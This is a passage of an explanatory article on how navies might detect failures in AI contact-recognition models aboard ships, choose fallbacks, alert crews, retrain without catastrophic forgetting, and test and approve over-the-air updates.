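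The test can also miss a subtle change, because M tends to grow only if the second network guesses correctly more than 62% of the time. If 80% of its guesses are correct, the alarm takes about 26 contacts. M also tends to shrink while nothing is happening, which delays the alarm when a change does come. After 100 ordinary contacts with half the guesses correct, M has fallen to about 0.000006 and needs 44 correct guesses in a row to reach 100. The simulated camera fault avoided this problem because it began at the start of the test. A crew could restart the test every day, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, which could mean up to about four false alarms a year.

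### What to do with a warning

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a warning system for ships that steer themselves. One AI model describes the camera image in a sentence, another turns the sentence into numbers, and software compares these with stored descriptions of normal scenes. An unusual scene can trigger a fallback manoeuvre, which a human can override. A merchant ship can often slow down while somebody looks at the problem, but a warship with a missile approaching cannot wait, so its fallback has to keep the defence working.

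The system could fall back on hand-written rules, but this helps only if the rules do better than the model on the contacts that the detector flags. Suppose the model misses 10% of flagged missiles and the rules miss 20%. Switching to the rules then doubles the missed threats. If heavy rain raises the model's misses to 40% and leaves the rules at 20%, switching halves the missed threats. Developers need to compare the two on flagged contacts alone, because the detector may flag inputs that the model handles well, as it did with the noise-free vehicle images.

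Asking the crew takes time, and an early interception may leave them only 21 seconds to decide. If most warnings are about harmless contacts, the crew will learn to ignore them, as the former destroyer commander feared would happen with radar clutter. The display could interrupt the crew only for flagged contacts that might soon reach the ship, and mark the others quietly.

Software can also reduce the model's influence without switching it off. Rouzoumka and colleagues combine their two detectors with

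score = −[w × log(p_conventional) + (1 − w) × log(p_learned)]

Each p is the probability that clutter alone would give that detector such a high reading, so a small p is strong evidence of a target. If the conventional detector gives 0.001 and the learned one gives 0.5, the score with equal weights and natural logarithms is 3.8. Raising w, the conventional detector's weight, to 0.9 increases the score to 6.3, because the learned detector's weak evidence now counts for less. Engineers must recalculate the alarm threshold whenever they change the weights. On one unprocessed recording, a weighted combination did slightly worse than the conventional detector alone, so it may be best to give a poor model no weight.

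The software's response to a flag from the detector should also depend on the contact's label. If the detector flags a contact labelled "fishing boat", the software could change the label to "unknown" and prompt someone to look. If it flags one labelled "missile", the software could keep the alert but stop recommending a launch based on that label. The flag would then neither hide a threat nor help to justify firing on an airliner. This works only if the crew do not treat every unknown contact as hostile.

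### Recording, labelling and sending the data

A fallback limits the harm, but the model will keep failing in the new conditions until developers retrain it. The US Navy plans to routinely retrain its vessel-recognition aid, the Intelligent Perception System. Naval Today reports that ships will receive the updates over the air, so they will not have to return to port.

A ship cannot send everything it records, so its software has to choose. It should send flagged contacts, which are the most likely to add something new, and a random sample of unflagged ones. In the vehicle experiment, the detector failed to flag 44% to 77% of the errors, and developers would never see such errors if the ship sent only flagged contacts.

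People ashore then have to label the recordings from independent evidence, such as a second sensor or a later sighting, instead of accepting the model's own labels.

### Checking that old abilities survive

Training a model only on new data can make it worse at recognising old classes, because the new examples change parameters those classes depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *P-SER*, measured it with radar range profiles of ships and clusters of radar reflectors. They started with two simulated classes and added one at a time, without keeping the old data. Without any of their own safeguards, accuracy fell from 83% to 47% over eight updates.

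Some of that fall was inevitable, since choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. But much of it was avoidable, because when they froze the old network and added a small new module at each update, accuracy fell from the same 83% to 64%. Their full method, which also used the radar's geometry and calibration, ended at 81%.

On real radar data with six classes, final accuracy after four updates ranged from 44% to 77%, depending on the method. One method kept 150 examples of every old class but reached only 53%. Wang and colleagues also found that when their method misclassified ships from older classes, it often assigned them to classes added later. A self-defence model that had just learned about drone boats might start labelling fishing boats as drone boats. Navies have a good reason to store their old recordings, because they can then retrain on old and new data together.

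Each new version of the model needs its own test, even if the training data hardly change. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Their accuracy ranged from 88% to 97% on new simulated images like the training data, but from 11% to 96% on the real images from a steeper angle. The second test used only 114 images, but its small size cannot explain a gap this large. A retrained model could therefore match its predecessor in familiar conditions and behave quite differently in unfamiliar ones.

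Testers should replay a fixed set of past attacks and traffic through the old and new versions of the model and list every case that only the old one got right. Comparing overall accuracy can miss these losses, because it stays the same if the new version correctly identifies five more drones but five fewer missiles. Engineers also have to recalculate the nearest-neighbour threshold, because the new network produces different features.

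Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify a model before deployment. They also call for a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe for its stated use. Somebody must approve the safety case and then maintain it throughout service. Their update strategy sets out in advance how to respond to a warning, judge its importance and correct its cause. Naval Today does not say who will test or approve the planned updates. This matters more because DefenseScoop describes the earlier kit as a way to update systems "automatically".

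### How fast to update

Fast updates are valuable in a war. Applied Intuition, which makes the Navy's system, says they improve accuracy and reduce the operators' workload. Suppose a ship meets two drones of a new type each day, and an update would cut the share it fails to recognise from 40% to 10%. Each day of delay for testing would then add an expected 0.6 missed recognitions. Suppose also that an untested update has a 5% chance of a fault that makes the model miss another 30% of known missiles, and that five of those missiles arrive each day. The risk of a fault would add an expected 0.075 missed recognitions a day, one eighth as many, so in this example the ship should install the update early.

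A ship in another ocean that meets the known missiles but not the new drone gets no benefit from the update, only the risk. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which could affect thousands of harmless contacts. If every ship installs the update on the same day, any fault in it will affect them all at once. An urgent update should therefore go first to the ships that need it.

A navy can also update the model somewhat faster without giving up the tests. The new version can run in the background alongside the old one, so that engineers can compare the two on real traffic before the crew rely on it. In a busy area, it might take only days to collect the 3,000 or so harmless tracks needed for the false-alarm test described earlier, but engineers must still replay recorded attacks. Keeping the old version aboard would let the crew restore it if the new one performed badly. Changing a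 threshold can be quicker still, because it leaves the network unchanged.

The Navy can practise recognising unfamiliar inputs and updating the model relatively safely on the vessel-recognition system, because it advises sailors about ships they can often see for themselves. If the same equipment later runs a model that identifies missiles, the Navy will need much stronger evidence before sending a new version to a ship at sea.
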